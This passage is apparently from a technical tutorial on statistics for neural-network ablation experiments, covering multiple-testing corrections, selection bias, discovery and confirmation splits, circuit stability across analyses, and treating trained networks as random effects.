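Both tests are significant at the 5% level, so the researcher can conclude that the interaction lies within the bounds. The 90% confidence interval, −0.06 to 0.08, gives the same answer because all of it lies between −0.10 and 0.10. If the mazes came from 40 templates and the standard error were 0.067, the larger of the two p-values would be about 0.09, and the researcher could not draw that conclusion.

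The bound should depend on the claim. A bound of 10 points would be too wide for channels with single effects of 4 and 8 points, because it would allow an interaction almost as large as the two effects combined. If the true interaction is zero and $V = 0.64$, an 80% chance of passing the test takes about 550 independent trials for a bound of 10 points, 2,200 for 5 points and 13,700 for 2 points. Showing that two channels act independently can therefore take far more data than showing that they interact.

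*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses equivalence tests with bounds fixed in advance and compares two samples from the same model to check the method. An ablation experiment with random runs can include a similar check. The researcher runs the intact network four times per trial with independent seeds, labels the runs as if they came from the four versions, and tests for an interaction. Over many repetitions of this check, a valid test at the 5% level should find an interaction in about 5% of them.

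An equivalence test on the mean can't rule out interactions that cancel across trials, as they could in the digit network. Such interactions would often make $D_i$ equal to 1 or −1, but randomness in the runs can do that too. Repeating all four runs on each maze with new seeds can distinguish the two, because a real interaction will tend to have the same sign each time for a given maze, while noise will not.

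## Testing many channels and choosing among them

A researcher who does not know which channels matter may test them all. If a layer has 128 channels and none has any effect, about six will still pass a significance threshold of 0.05 ($0.05 \times 128 = 6.4$). The layer also has $128 \times 127/2 = 8{,}128$ pairs of channels, and if no pair interacts, about 406 will pass the same threshold.

In 2009, neuroscientists demonstrated the problem by putting a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis that didn't correct for the number of brain locations tested found some that appeared to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with a language model whose weights are random, so it has learned nothing. Of the many directions tested in its layers, some correlate at $p < 0.05$ with whether a film review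 is positive.

### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, $m$. It controls the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false positive. Each channel without an effect has at most a $0.05/m$ chance of passing, so the chance that any of them passes is at most 0.05. The corrected threshold is 0.00039 for 128 channels and about 0.000006 for all 8,128 pairs of channels.

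Such thresholds are hard to reach with permutation tests. With $N$ permutations, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(N+1)$, so a pair can pass only if there are at least about 163,000 permutations. A sign-flip test also needs at least 19 templates, because 18 give too few sign patterns. If the null distribution consists of the layer's other pairs, no pair can pass, because even the pair that ranks first, as some pair must, has a p-value of 1/8,128.

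Holm's procedure controls the same error but can find more effects. Suppose a researcher tests eight channels and sorts them by p-value:

| Channel | $t$ | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.29 | 0.001 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| B | 2.88 | 0.004 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| C | 2.65 | 0.008 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| D | 2.21 | 0.027 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| E | 2.17 | 0.030 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
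| F | 2.05 | 0.040 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| G | 1.28 | 0.20 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| H | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without correction, six channels are significant. Bonferroni compares every p-value with 0.05/8, or 0.0063, and passes only A and B. Holm's procedure works down the list:

1. Compare the smallest p-value with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7, the next with 0.05/6, and so on.
2. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold.
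3. Declare every channel before that point significant.

It stops at D, so A, B and C pass. To see why the later thresholds can be looser, suppose $m_0$ of the $m$ channels truly have no effect. At most $m - m_0$ channels can come before the first of these in the list, so its threshold is at most $0.05/m_0$. A false positive therefore requires one of $m_0$ p-values to fall below $0.05/m_0$, which has a probability of at most 0.05 even if the p-values aren't independent. Wilam used this procedure when comparing 16 Python constructs with random neurons.

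### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the average share of false positives among the channels declared significant. For a rate of 5%:

1. Sort the p-values and give the one at rank $k$ a threshold of $0.05k/m$.
2. Find the lowest row in the list whose p-value is at or below its threshold.
3. Declare that channel and every channel above it significant.

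In the example, this row is E, so A to E pass. D passes even though its p-value is above its threshold. If none of the eight channels had an effect, $8 \times 0.030 = 0.24$ of them would pass a cut-off of 0.030 on average, which is just under 5% of the five that passed.

Controlling the false discovery rate suits a first scan, where a few false positives only lead to some follow-up work, but a claim about one channel needs family-wise control. Ahmad and colleagues held the false discovery rate at 5% in the dose study, which allows for roughly three false discoveries among their 68 directions.

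The false discovery rate is an average over repetitions of the experiment, so any one list can contain a larger share of false positives. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) overlooks this when it suggests that researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". The paper uses knockoffs, another way to control the false discovery rate. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that keeps its correlations with the other features but has no link of its own to the task. A feature passes if it predicts the task better than its copy by a wide enough margin. But this tests only prediction, so a feature can pass even if the network doesn't use it.

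The choice of correction sometimes makes little difference. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026), which tests large numbers of candidate structures in neural networks, reports almost the same results under several corrections because a gap of several orders of magnitude separated the small p-values from the large ones. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) applies Benjamini-Hochberg to three types of intervention in six language models, and 14 of the 18 results remain significant. In at least one of the other four, the score was already at its ceiling, so the test could not have found an effect. Such a test still counts towards $m$ and makes the thresholds for the others stricter.

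### The maximum-statistic test

Ablation effects are often correlated because removing any one of several channels makes the same trials harder. Bonferroni and Holm remain valid but are stricter than necessary. Benjamini-Hochberg is valid for independent tests and for certain kinds of positive correlation. The Benjamini-Yekutieli version is valid for any kind of correlation, but it divides the thresholds by $1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1m$, or about 5.4 for 128 channels. Correlation also makes false positives cluster, so most scans may have none and a few may have many.

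The maximum-statistic test controls the family-wise error rate and takes the correlations from the data. For the eight channels, with trials grouped into templates:

1. Toss one coin per template. On heads, reverse the sign of *every* channel's average effect on that template.
2. Recalculate the eight $t$ statistics and record only the largest, ignoring signs. If they are 0.4, −1.1, 0.9, −2.3, 0.2, 1.5, −0.7 and 0.1, record 2.3.
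3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until there are $N$ maxima, for example 9,999.
4. For each channel, count the maxima at least as large as its original $t$. If there are $b$ of them, its corrected p-value is $(b+1)/(N+1)$.

If 320 maxima reach 2.65, for example, channel C has a corrected p-value of 0.032. The method is standard in brain imaging, where researchers run one test per location. As *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains, a scan contains at least one false positive exactly when the largest statistic exceeds the threshold, so the distribution of the maximum gives the right threshold.

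Using the same coin flips for all channels preserves their correlations. If the eight effects are independent, 5% of the maxima exceed about 2.73, and only A and B pass, as with Bonferroni. If every pair has a correlation of 0.8, the threshold falls to about 2.5 and C passes too. If the eight effects were exact copies, the threshold would be 1.96, the same as for a single test. The permutation test therefore gains little over Bonferroni or Holm when the channels are nearly independent. *PERMUTOOLS*, the description of a software package for these tests, calls both corrections overly conservative, but how conservative they are depends on the correlations.

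The test needs far fewer permutations than a Bonferroni correction because the maximum accounts for the number of tests. With 9,999 sign flips, a scan of all 8,128 pairs can give a corrected p-value of 0.0001. The flips reuse the stored scores, so they don't require running the network again.

If effects in either direction count, the researcher should take the maximum of the absolute values. *Controlling the familywise error rate in widefield optical neuroimaging of functional connectivity* makes this point about brain images, and it applies to channels too, because ablating a channel can improve a score. The researcher should also use $t$ statistics instead of raw effects, since otherwise the noisiest channels would set the threshold for all of them.

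For any correction, $m$ must include every test that could have led to a claim. *Mega‐analysis methods in ENIGMA* advises brain researchers to count the different measurements and hypotheses as well as the locations. Testing 128 channels with two replacement values and three scores means running 768 tests, even if the researcher reports only one of the six combinations.

### Inflated estimates after selection

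Suppose all 128 channels have a true effect of 1 point, and the estimates have independent errors, each with a standard error of 2 points. The largest of the 128 errors is about 2.6 standard errors on average, so the largest observed effect will be about $1 + 2.6 \times 2 \approx 6$ points. The channel with that estimate is no more important than the others, and its true effect is about a sixth of the estimate.

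Selecting channels by significance also exaggerates their effects. About nine channels will pass an uncorrected test in the harmful direction, with an average estimate of 4.8 points. Correcting for multiple tests makes the exaggeration worse, because an estimate has to reach 7.1 points, seven times the true effect, to pass the Bonferroni threshold. With this correction, there is only about a 14% chance here that any channel passes.

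The inflation is smaller if the errors are positively correlated, because such errors spread the estimates less. With a correlation of 0.5, the largest observed effect would be about 4.7 points.

### Choosing channels by score, activation or eye

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes circular analysis, in which researchers use the same data to select what to test and then to test it. Choosing the channels with the largest ablation effects and then testing those effects on the same trials is a clear example.

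Selecting trials can be circular too. The same article gives the example of neuroscientists who split neurons by their activity before a treatment and find that the treatment raises activity in the quiet neurons and lowers it in the active ones. Much of this change can be due to chance, since neurons that happened to be unusually quiet tend to return to their normal level.

Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of solving each maze, and ablating a channel changes nothing. A researcher runs the intact agent once and sorts the mazes by whether it solved them. On the solved mazes, the intact score is 100% and the ablated score is about 80%, an apparent effect of 20 points. On the failed mazes, the scores are 0% and about 80%, an apparent effect of −80 points. The channel's effect seems to differ by 100 points between easy and hard mazes, but the whole difference comes from the sorting. Sorting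 the mazes by one intact run and measuring the effect with a second intact run removes the error.

Choosing channels by activation size can exaggerate the effect of ablation even though it doesn't use the ablated scores, because channels that happen to be very active on the sampled inputs may also have unusually large effects on those inputs. In Ranka and Chopra's study of illusions, the reduction was smaller when they selected the channels using other pictures. The random controls also need to match the chosen channels in activation size.

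Selection by eye is the hardest to correct for because nobody knows how many alternatives the researcher considered. Mini and colleagues chose their 11 cheese-tracking channels by eye, and a layer of 128 channels has about 2.4 quadrillion possible sets of 11, far too many for a Bonferroni correction. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* observes that researchers often alternate between preliminary plots and tests for months, until they lose track of which came first.

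An automatic rule for choosing a layer can still be arbitrary when layers tie. Jiang found that on the bracket task, linear probes reached exactly 100% accuracy at two to four consecutive layers, so the layer selected depended on how the code broke ties. In a four-layer Mamba model, the code chose one layer in some training runs and the next layer in others. Removing the probe's direction eliminated 12 to 14% of the accuracy above guessing at one of these layers and none at the other. This discrepancy could easily be mistaken for a difference between the trained networks. Jiang therefore always took the earliest layer within half a point of the best.

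### Discovery and confirmation trials

The general remedy is to divide the trials into a discovery set and a confirmation set. The researcher explores the discovery trials in any way, writes down the chosen channels and the planned test, and then runs that test once on the confirmation trials. Chance patterns in the discovery trials do not carry over to the confirmation trials, so the confirmation estimates are not inflated by the choice of channels. In the example with 128 equal channels, the channel with an observed effect of 6 points would have an expected effect of 1 point on new trials. Only the channels tested on the confirmation trials count towards $m$. All the mazes from one template must go into the same set, or the two sets will share some of their chance patterns.

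If the number of trials is fixed, splitting them between discovery and testing reduces power. Suppose one of 128 channels has a true effect of four standard errors when measured on 400 independent trials, and the others have none. Testing all the channels on all the trials with a Bonferroni correction detects the effect about 67% of the time. With 200 trials for discovery, the channel's estimated effect is among the five largest about 85% of the time. A Bonferroni test of those five channels on the other 200 trials then detects it about 60% of the time, so the overall power is about 51%.

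The comparison reverses if new trials are easy to generate, as with mazes, and computing time is the constraint. Running the intact network and 128 ablated versions on 400 trials takes 51,600 runs. Discovery on 200 trials uses half of these, and the other half is enough to test the intact network and five ablated versions on 4,300 new trials each, which is almost certain to detect an effect of this size. The overall power is about 85%.

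Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, suggests saving more runs by dropping clearly weak candidates early. With separate confirmation trials, a researcher can do this by any rule. Without them, the final interval has to allow for repeated checks, because an experimenter who keeps looking has more chances to see a lucky result. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks. For a score between 0 and 1 after $n$ trials, the simplest has a half-width of

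$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted error rate. The $\delta_n$ add up to $\delta$ over all possible values of $n$, so the method is a Bonferroni correction over time with unequal shares. At $n = 2{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the half-width is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for the corresponding interval with a single planned check. Correcting for 128 channels as well increases it only to 0.078. A second method that adapts to the variance of the scores gave half-widths of about 0.005 in Asiaee's tests on GPT-2 small.

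### Hypotheses fixed in advance

A researcher who names one channel before seeing any results doesn't need to correct for multiple testing. An effect of 2.8 standard errors has an 80% chance of passing a single test at the 0.05 level, but only a 23% chance in a corrected scan of 128 channels. An interaction of 2.8 standard errors has a 4% chance in a corrected scan of all pairs of those channels.

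The prediction must also specify the replacement value, the score and the rule for excluding trials, since each leaves room for choice. Jiang named eight primary ablation tests, covering two tasks, two models and two types of control, and applied Holm's procedure to them. With 500 random directions as controls, the smallest possible p-value was 1/501, which is below 0.02 even when multiplied by eight. With 128 primary tests, 500 controls would have been too few for any result to be significant.

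Researchers can draw hypotheses from a network's weights, which contain no noise from the choice of inputs. Ahmad and colleagues chose their candidate directions from the weights alone and did not change the list after starting the interventions. They had already noticed the core neurons in the activations, but their search of the weights found them independently.

### Screening for pairs

To avoid testing all 8,128 pairs, a researcher might first find the channels with significant single effects and test interactions only among those. If 20 channels qualify, there are 190 pairs and the Bonferroni threshold rises from 0.000006 to 0.00026.

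This screen misses channels that can substitute for each other. If either of two channels is enough for the task, ablating one alone has no effect, so neither qualifies. Ahmad and colleagues found directions that had almost no influence in the intact model but responded once they had altered the core. Choosing channels by activity is no better. In *Phase-Amplitude Coupling and Phase Synchronization*, a study of people recalling personal memories, the brain regions whose activity increased were almost absent from the networks of connected regions. The researchers found this only because they had analysed the whole brain.

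The screen can also create false interactions if it uses the same trials as the test. It favours channels whose effects were overestimated on those trials. The interaction is the joint effect minus both single effects, so overestimating either single effect tends to make the interaction too low. If the four average scores are equally noisy and both single effects are 3 points too high, the interaction will be 4 points too low on average. Two unrelated channels may then appear to belong to one chain. Testing the selected pairs on new trials removes this bias, but cannot recover the pairs that the screen missed.

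A researcher who already suspects that one channel has a backup can skip the screen and test that channel with each of the other 127, at a threshold of 0.00039. Otherwise, the researcher can screen every pair on a small number of discovery trials. This takes 8,257 versions of the network, or about 413,000 runs at 50 trials each. Suppose the interaction values have a standard deviation of 0.8, as in the earlier maze example, and the researcher runs confirmation tests on the 81 pairs with the largest positive interactions in the screen. A pair with an interaction of 50 points has about a 98% chance of being among the 81, compared with about 10% for a pair with an interaction of 12 points.

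## Whether the finding survives new data, methods and training runs

A p-value supports conclusions only about the population the researcher sampled. Suppose a researcher ablates one channel of a maze agent on 1,000 independently generated mazes and gets $p = 0.0001$. The mazes varied at random, so the result supports a claim about other mazes from the same generator. But the agent, the replacement value and the scoring method were the same on every trial, so the p-value doesn't show what would happen if any of those changed.

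### Four kinds of repetition

| What the researcher changes | Claim that a repeated result supports |
|---|---|
| The inputs | The effect holds for other inputs of the same kind |
| The replacement value or the score | The effect does not depend on that choice |
| The random seed of the analysis | The analysis used enough random draws |
| The trained network | This training procedure tends to produce the effect |

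An analysis seed determines choices such as which input supplies a resampled activation or which channels go into a control set. In some papers, "five seeds" may instead refer to five samples of inputs or five training runs, which support very different claims.

More trials can't replace more networks. If training happened to give this agent an unusually important channel, all 1,000 mazes would reflect that accident.

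### Overlap between selected sets

When a researcher repeats a search for important channels, the new search may select different ones. The Jaccard index measures how much two sets $S$ and $T$ overlap:

$$J(S,T) = \frac{|S \cap T|}{|S \cup T|}.$$

If one analysis selects channels 3, 7, 12 and 20, and another selects 7, 12, 20 and 31, they share three of the five distinct channels, so the Jaccard index is 0.6. The index is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no channels in common.

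The index depends on the sizes of the sets. A set of 10 channels and a set of 40 can't have an index above 0.25, even if the larger set contains the smaller one. Two random sets of $k$ channels from a layer of $n$ have an index of about $k/(2n-k)$, which is 0.04 for 11 channels out of 128 and 0.33 for 64 out of 128.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) used the index to test how stable circuits are. They studied GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks, including the names task. They drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts and repeated the whole search on each. The resulting circuits had an average index of 0.561, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. The average was 0.790 when they generated new datasets and 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts.

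Bootstrap samples gave less stable circuits than new datasets, which is odd because an average over a bootstrap sample should vary about as much as an average over a new sample of the same size. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than to sampling noise, but the two results may not be directly comparable. For example, they did not paraphrase the prompts for one of the three tasks.

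They trace the instability partly to how much each connection's effect varies across prompts. When they measured these effects exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation was often about half the mean. With a common gradient-based approximation, it often exceeded the mean. Averaging the exact measurements over 100 independent prompts would still give a fairly precise estimate, with a standard error of about 5% of the mean.

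When channels are selected by a cut-off, small measurement errors can cause large changes in the selected set. Suppose two channels have true effects of 3.0 and 2.8 points, each measured with an independent standard error of 0.5, and only one place remains in the set. The weaker channel will be selected in about 39% of repetitions. The set then looks unstable, although each estimate is usually within half a point of the true effect.

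Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit should have an average index of at least 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples to be called stable. Two sets of equal size must share about 89% of their members to have an index of 0.8. The threshold also needs to be compared with chance, because two random sets that each contain 90% of a layer's channels have an index of about 0.82.

Researchers can run this check on channels using the stored scores from single-channel ablations. They resample the inputs, or whole templates if the trials are clustered, then recalculate each channel's average effect and select the set again. Counting how often each channel is selected across resamples shows whether the whole set is unstable or only a few channels near the cut-off.

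### Sets that change from input to input

Averaging over inputs can also hide differences in which components are important for each input. Li and Subramani therefore found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 inputs per task, containing the 10% of units with the highest scores. They then kept the units that appeared in at least half of these circuits.

The shared set covered 88.6% of a typical single-input circuit when the units were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, but only 3.9% when they were individual MLP neurons. Even so, ablating the few shared neurons usually lowered accuracy more than ablating random neurons matched in number and type, and it damaged their own task far more than other tasks. Recurring units are not always important, however. On a Boolean logic task, ablating the heads and blocks that appeared in most circuits did little more damage than ablating the matched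 controls.

These experiments used zero ablation. Li and Subramani repeated them with mean ablation and report that their conclusions still hold, so the results are less likely to be an artifact of setting activations to zero.

The scoring method made a larger difference. Two methods applied to the same task selected sets of heads and blocks with an average index of 0.23, while one of those methods applied to two different tasks selected sets with an index of 0.56. A researcher who compared two tasks using a different method for each could easily mistake an effect of the method for a difference between the tasks.

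### Thousands of defensible analyses

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied seven choices at once for the names task in GPT-2 small: the method of scoring connections, the type of ablation, the source of the altered prompts, the performance score, the rule for circuit size, the wording of the prompts and the sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the others did not meet the size rule.

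Pairs of circuits had an average overlap index of 0.14 and a median of 0.04. Two random sets of 200 connections, the median circuit size, would have an index of about 0.003. The selected circuits therefore overlap much more than they would by chance, but they still share few connections.

However, much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, with each size at least roughly double the one before. About four in five pairs contained circuits of different sizes, and about 18% contained one of the smallest and one of the largest, which limits their index to at most 0.001. The type of ablation and the source of the altered prompts together explained most of the variation in size.

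Mahale compared the conclusions as well as the sets by turning each circuit into a short standard statement about its size and the layers that contributed most. Of the two most common statements, one attributed the behaviour to early layers and the other attributed it to late layers. The statements from two analyses differed 73% of the time, compared with 68% for random circuits of the same sizes.

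When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, real circuits were more consistent than random ones. The statements differed in 27% of comparisons for real circuits and 42% for random ones, so the search finds real structure, although its circuits can still lead to different conclusions. The pooled comparison is misleading because random circuits with at least 1,000 connections include every part of the model and so all produce the same statement, which makes random circuits seem more consistent than real ones.

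Standardising the performance score lowered the overall disagreement from 73% to 59%. Using the same sample of prompts lowered it by only 0.1 percentage points, so testing new prompts alone would not have revealed most of the uncertainty. The study covers one model and one task. Mahale planned a replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026.

### Different sets that do the same job

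Two sets of channels can have little overlap and still describe the same mechanism. If either of two channels is enough for a task, a search for a small sufficient set may keep one the first time it is run and the other the next time.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* using a copying task, in which a model is given a sequence of words followed by its beginning again and has to predict the next word. They varied how common the words were and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. In the largest model, two circuits from separate samples of equally common words had an index of only 0.385, compared with 0.366 for words of different frequency.

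The circuits were more alike in what they could do. A circuit found on one sample worked about as well on another sample of the same kind. Connections that appeared in the circuit for only one frequency range also helped with the other ranges. Adding these connections to a core shared by all the circuits improved accuracy on the other ranges by 81 to 97% of the gain on the range where the search had found them.

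The remaining advantage on the original range was small but statistically significant under resample ablation. The table shows the accuracy gains, in percentage points, on the original range and the other ranges.

| Model | Resample: original, others | Zero: original, others | Mean: original, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 30.4, 28.2 | 12.7, 12.7 | 40.1, 38.6 |
| Pythia-410M | 45.0, 43.4 | 0.1, 0.2 | 36.1, 29.3 |
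| Pythia-1B | 51.3, 48.5 | 0.1, 0.1 | 42.7, 35.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 75.6, 73.3 | 0.4, 0.3 | 14.1, 9.3 |

Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that resampling probably created the advantage, because it was not significant under zero or mean ablation. The table gives little support for this in the three larger models, where zero ablation left almost no gain to compare and mean ablation gave a larger but less certain advantage of 5 to 7 points. In a second task, they themselves warn that significance under one type of ablation but not another does not show that the two disagree.

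A positive control supports their method more convincingly, because it shows that the test can detect different mechanisms. They trained small transformers to follow either a copying rule or a memorised rule, depending on the first token of the prompt. In six of these networks, separate ablations confirmed that the rules used different components. The circuits for the two rules had an index of 0.21, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

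Mahale disputes that circuits from different analyses are interchangeable. Pairs of circuits in that study were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.015. Kappa measures agreement beyond what the circuits' accuracies would produce by chance, with 0 for none and 1 for perfect agreement. The circuits were therefore often right on different prompts.

The raw agreement in the copying study, 78 to 93% in the four larger models, doesn't settle the dispute, because two circuits with 92% accuracy and unrelated errors would agree on $0.92^2 + 0.08^2$, or about 85%, of inputs. The transfer results are better evidence for a common mechanism. Both studies could be right, because Bayat Makou and colleagues mostly held the method fixed and changed the inputs, while Mahale changed the method.

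Researchers can check whether two channel sets $S$ and $T$ contain substitutes for each other by testing for a positive interaction between the channels only in $S$ and those only in $T$.

### A guarantee against small changes in the data

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a way to make selection more stable, and they test it on feature channels in convolutional networks. For each ImageNet class, they selected channels from 3,840 candidates in ResNet-101:

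1. Start with 50 images of the class and delete each one with a probability of 60%.
2. Select the highest-scoring channels on the remaining images.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Keep a channel if the evidence shows, with 99.9% confidence, that its selection probability exceeds 95%.

Channels that the procedure can neither confidently include nor confidently exclude stay out of the final set.

The guarantee covers one added, removed or replaced image. If someone replaces an image, the procedure deletes that image in 60% of runs, so those runs are unaffected. At worst, the other 40% all stop selecting the channel. A channel with a selection probability above 95% would therefore still be selected in more than $95 - 40 = 55\%$ of runs, which is a majority. For $r$ changes, a deletion probability $q$ and a cut-off $t$, the same argument requires $q^r \ge 1.5 - t$. With more images, researchers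 can delete a larger share of them and tolerate more changes. Anani and colleagues reached a tolerance of 59 changes with 1,000 images per class.

Their theorem states that the procedure's final decision about the channel stays the same, which is slightly more than this argument proves. Suppose the selection method rejects a channel whenever a run includes one particular photograph. Without that photograph in the dataset, the method selects the channel in every run. Swapping it in for another photograph lowers this to 60% of runs. That is still a majority, but it is below the 95% cut-off, so a complete rerun would leave the channel out.

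Anani and colleagues also repeated the procedure with 40 random seeds for each of 100 classes, and the selected sets had an average overlap index of 0.973. They present this as an answer to the instability that Méloux and colleagues found. The seeds changed only which images the procedure deleted from the same 50, and the network stayed the same. The high overlap therefore shows that 1,000 runs are enough to give a repeatable answer, but not that new images or a newly trained network would give the same channels. When Anani and colleagues searched again on other collections of photographs, the certified sets were generally more stable than ordinary ones, although both varied widely on one collection.

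Stable selection also does not show that the channels are specific to a class. With all other channels set to zero, the network recognised 95% of the class's ImageNet images, compared with 78% when intact. On a collection of difficult photographs, it recognised 94%, compared with 7% when intact. These tests used only images of that class, so a network that assigned every image to it would score 100%. Testing on images of other classes would show whether the selected channels distinguish the class or merely bias the network towards it.

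### What carries over from circuits to channels

Any method that ranks connections or channels and applies a cut-off can select different sets when the scores are close. Redundancy can also make different channel sets equally useful. Changing the replacement value can reorder channels, as it did in the two-channel toy network.

The overlap figures may not carry over to channel ablation. A layer of 128 channels has far fewer candidates than the 32,491 connections in Mahale's study, and a researcher can ablate every channel directly instead of using a gradient approximation. It is also unclear whether convolutional channels behave more like the heads and blocks that recur across inputs or like the neurons that mostly do not. Only the ResNet results here directly concern convolutional channels.

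### Matching channels across trained networks

Channel numbers are arbitrary. If $P$ reorders the channels of a layer, and the next layer's weights change to match, the network computes exactly the same function:

$$W_2 P^{\top}\sigma(P W_1 x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x).$$

Ablating channel 12 in five networks therefore does not repeat one experiment five times. The researcher first has to find the corresponding channel in each network:

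1. Run both networks on the same inputs and record every channel's activation at each grid position.
2. Calculate the correlation between each channel in one network and each channel in the other.
3. Choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation, which a standard assignment algorithm can find.
4. Check the pairs on new inputs, and reject those below a minimum correlation fixed in advance.

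Pairing the most similar channels first can leave other channels poorly matched. Suppose channel A1 has correlations of 0.90 with B1 and 0.85 with B2, while A2 has correlations of 0.80 with B1 and 0.10 with B2. Pairing A1 with B1 leaves only B2 for A2, but pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives two good matches.

Some channels have no counterpart in another network, which may spread the same feature over several channels. Matching channels by their ablation effects would also be circular if the aim is to test whether those effects recur. A researcher can instead apply the same selection rule in every network, such as choosing the channel that best predicts the goal's position on discovery mazes, and then ablate the chosen channels on new mazes. This tests the rule and does not require one-to-one matches. The Sokoban replication applied a common rule but did not ablate the chosen channels.

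### Networks as a random factor

To generalise to future training runs, the analysis has to treat the networks as a random sample. Let $D_{ri}$ be the interaction measured in network $r$ on maze $i$. If every network attempts the same mazes, a suitable model is

$$D_{ri} = \mu + u_r + v_i + e_{ri},$$

where $\mu$ is the average interaction, $u_r$ is the network's departure from it, $v_i$ is the maze's departure and $e_{ri}$ is the remaining variation. Treating both $u_r$ and $v_i$ as random effects allows a conclusion about new networks and new mazes.

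If each of $R$ networks instead gets its own $n$ independent mazes, the standard error of the average is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_N^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_T^2}{Rn}},$$

where $\sigma_N$ is the standard deviation of the true interaction between networks and $\sigma_T$ is the standard deviation between trials within one network. Suppose these are 10 and 80 percentage points:

| Networks | Mazes per network | Standard error |
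|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10.3 points |
| 5 | 200 | 5.1 points |
| 20 | 50 | 3.4 points |
| 1 | Unlimited | 10.0 points |

A researcher with one network and 1,000 mazes would calculate a standard error of only 2.5 points, because they cannot estimate $\sigma_N$ from a single network. Spreading the same number of trials over 20 networks gives a much better estimate for the training procedure, although training the networks may take far more compute than running the trials.

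Suppose five networks have average interactions of 12, 15, 3, 9 and 11 points. Their mean is 10 and their standard deviation is 4.5, so the standard error is 2.0. With five networks, the 95% interval uses a multiplier of 2.78 instead of 1.96 and runs from 4.4 to 15.6 points ($p \approx 0.007$). This calculation assumes that the interactions are roughly normally distributed across networks. A sign-flip test doesn't need that assumption, but it can't reach significance with only five networks.

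That interval is for the average across networks. If the same assumption holds, the 95% range for the interaction in one more network is about −4 to 24 points. So the next network could have no interaction even if the training procedure produces a positive one on average.

Any rule for excluding failed networks also limits the conclusion. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers for their positive control. Seven learned both rules, and six of those used separate components. Their result held in all six, but it applies only to networks that pass both checks.
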